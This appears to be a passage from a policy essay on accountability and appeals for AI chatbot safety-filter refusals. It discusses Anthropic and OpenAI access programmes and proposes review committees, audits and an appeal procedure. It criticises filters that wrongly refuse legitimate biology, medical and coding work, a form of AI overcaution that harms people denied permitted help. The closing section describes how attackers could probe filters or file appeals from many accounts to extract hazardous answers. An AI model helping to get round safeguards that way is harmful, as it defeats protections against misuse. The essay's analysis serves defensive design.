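A small testing firm without the usual accreditation can qualify for the second tier if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic mentions no appeal to anyone else. It also warns that approved users may still have permitted work blocked.

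Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology filters, so Anthropic has a separate programme for life scientists. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August 2026 that the first participants had enrolled and that Fable models would continue to block professional biology questions.

Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, only vetted organisations can get access, and the company can end it without a refund. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use its specialised biology model since September. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

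In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one user complained that researchers in small university laboratories often pay for personal accounts and can't get enterprise access. A few angry posts aren't enough evidence to tell how common this is, but a biologist whose institution won't apply can't use OpenAI's programme for organisations.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells developers to contact the company's support team about a single mistaken refusal. Their reports may improve the filter, but the company doesn't promise a decision on the case or a deadline. It publishes figures about its filters, such as the 85% cut in blocked biology requests, but not about complaints. Neither company's programme documents give figures for how many applicants it rejected or how many reported refusals proved to be mistakes.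 Despite its delays, the government's appeals panel publishes a log of appeals and its results.

### Who should sign the decision?

A chatbot user sees only the software's refusal, but people defined the harm, set the threshold and chose the safety margin. Sometimes the government is involved. In June 2026, while export controls kept Fable 5 offline, Anthropic worked with officials on a new security filter. It blocked a reported way around the safeguards more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. A programmer whose debugging was interrupted had no way to know who had decided that the extra false alarms were acceptable. Anthropic should answer for the filter because it chose to deploy it, but officials who demand a stricter one should have to put the demand on record.

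Contracts currently assign responsibility mainly for misuse. Under OpenAI's biology terms, most customers must cover other people's claims if someone uses their access in violation of the terms. The terms do not promise to compensate a customer whose legitimate work OpenAI blocks.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes making named people answerable for withholding hazardous material from AI safety papers. A committee made up of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would sign a form covering who could misuse the material and how, how likely and severe the harm is, what could reduce it, how much to release, and when to reconsider. The committee should not approve the restriction if any part of the form is missing. A public log would record the type of material withheld, the review date and the members' names. Anyone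 could appeal the decision to a new committee, at least half of whose members would be new to the case.

Naming people gives a challenger someone to argue with and makes it embarrassing to sign carelessly. The review date also means that the restriction can't continue indefinitely just because nobody raises it. But the form has no section for the benefit of release, so a committee could fill it in correctly and still withhold a finding that would do far more good than harm. Up to half of the appeal committee could also be people defending their own decision. Navaie tested a scoring system for the wider code on eight papers, but not the procedure for withholding material.

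A committee can review every decision about research papers, but not every refusal by a chatbot that turns down thousands of questions a day. A developer could instead have a committee approve each category of refusal and make a named manager responsible for how the filter applies it. Each category would need regular review. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, has researchers assess hazards before a project, by its midpoint and at the end, with an independent body checking their judgment.

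Managers would also need a reason to care about wrongful refusals. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Lauren Harper suggests financial penalties for leaders of government agencies that habitually overclassify, and awards for employees who successfully challenge a classification marking. A developer could similarly tie part of a manager's bonus to audit results, provided the audits count wrongful releases as well as wrongful refusals.

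### One refused question

Suppose a doctor at a small hospital is treating a farmworker poisoned by a pesticide. She asks a chatbot how long the patient's clothes will remain dangerous to staff, and a filter refuses because the chemical is on a hazard list. A better system might handle it like this:

1. The service tells her that a filter blocked the question, names the category and gives her a case number. It logs the question, the filter's version, the estimated chance of harm, the threshold and the manager responsible.
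2. She appeals by pressing a button and adding a line about her job.
3. A toxicologist cleared to read hazardous answers has the model write this one on a closed system. He finds that it is ordinary safety advice apart from one unnecessary detail, so he removes the detail and releases the rest. He records the harm, the benefit and what was already public.
4. He has 24 hours, a fixed deadline like the one *Freedman* requires of censors. If he is late, a second reviewer takes over and the company reports the delay in its published figures.
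5. The developer adds the case to the filter's tests, so that the next doctor doesn't have to appeal.
6. Every three months, other reviewers check a random sample of refusals, including ones nobody appealed, and a sample of released answers.
7. The rule that blocked her question expires after a year unless the manager renews it and gives reasons.

The doctor would still get her answer a day late, and in the meantime she should have phoned a poison centre. People who ask later would benefit most, which is why the fifth step matters so much. Without it, the service would repeat the mistake of the agencies that kept ignoring the appeals panel's rulings.

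Staffing for appeals looks manageable. If a service wrongly refuses 10,000 questions a day and 1% of those users appeal, reviewing each case for 16 minutes would take about 27 hours a day, or four people's work. If 10% appealed, the service would need about 34 people.

The audit takes even less time and gives a much better estimate of the error rate, because people who appeal aren't typical of everyone refused. Checking 400 random refusals would take about 107 hours. If 380 proved harmless, the company could be fairly confident that between 93% and 97% of all its refusals were of harmless questions. It would then have to decide whether the few dangerous questions were dangerous enough to justify refusing the harmless ones.

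### Would appeals help attackers?

A serious objection to allowing appeals is that an attacker could appeal many versions of the same question to learn what the filter allows. A detailed explanation would tell him what to change, and he could also pretend to be a doctor. In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic gave a similar reason for its hidden safeguards, saying that people can probe visible ones.

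Ordinary refusals already reveal where a filter draws the line, much faster than appeals would. A program can send a thousand questions in an hour and record which ones the filter blocks. Someone limited to three appeals a day would get about 90 decisions a month, each tied to an account the company can investigate. The company can also keep the reviewer's reasons in the log for auditors and tell the user only the result. A series of similar appeals might help the company find an attacker it would otherwise have missed.

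If refused answers were released automatically whenever reviewers missed a deadline, attackers could get them by filing more appeals than reviewers could handle in time. Automatic release therefore makes sense only where a wrongly released answer would do little harm.

Reviewers can also be fooled. If they wrongly release 5% of hazardous answers, an attacker who appeals the same question from 20 accounts has about a 64% chance of getting the answer, assuming each reviewer decides independently. Applying the first ruling to all later copies would reduce that chance to 5%, but only if the service can recognise the question when the attacker rewords it. For the few categories where one wrongful release could be catastrophic, a company could reasonably refuse individual appeals and rely on random audits, which can correct the filter without giving the answer to anyone who asks.
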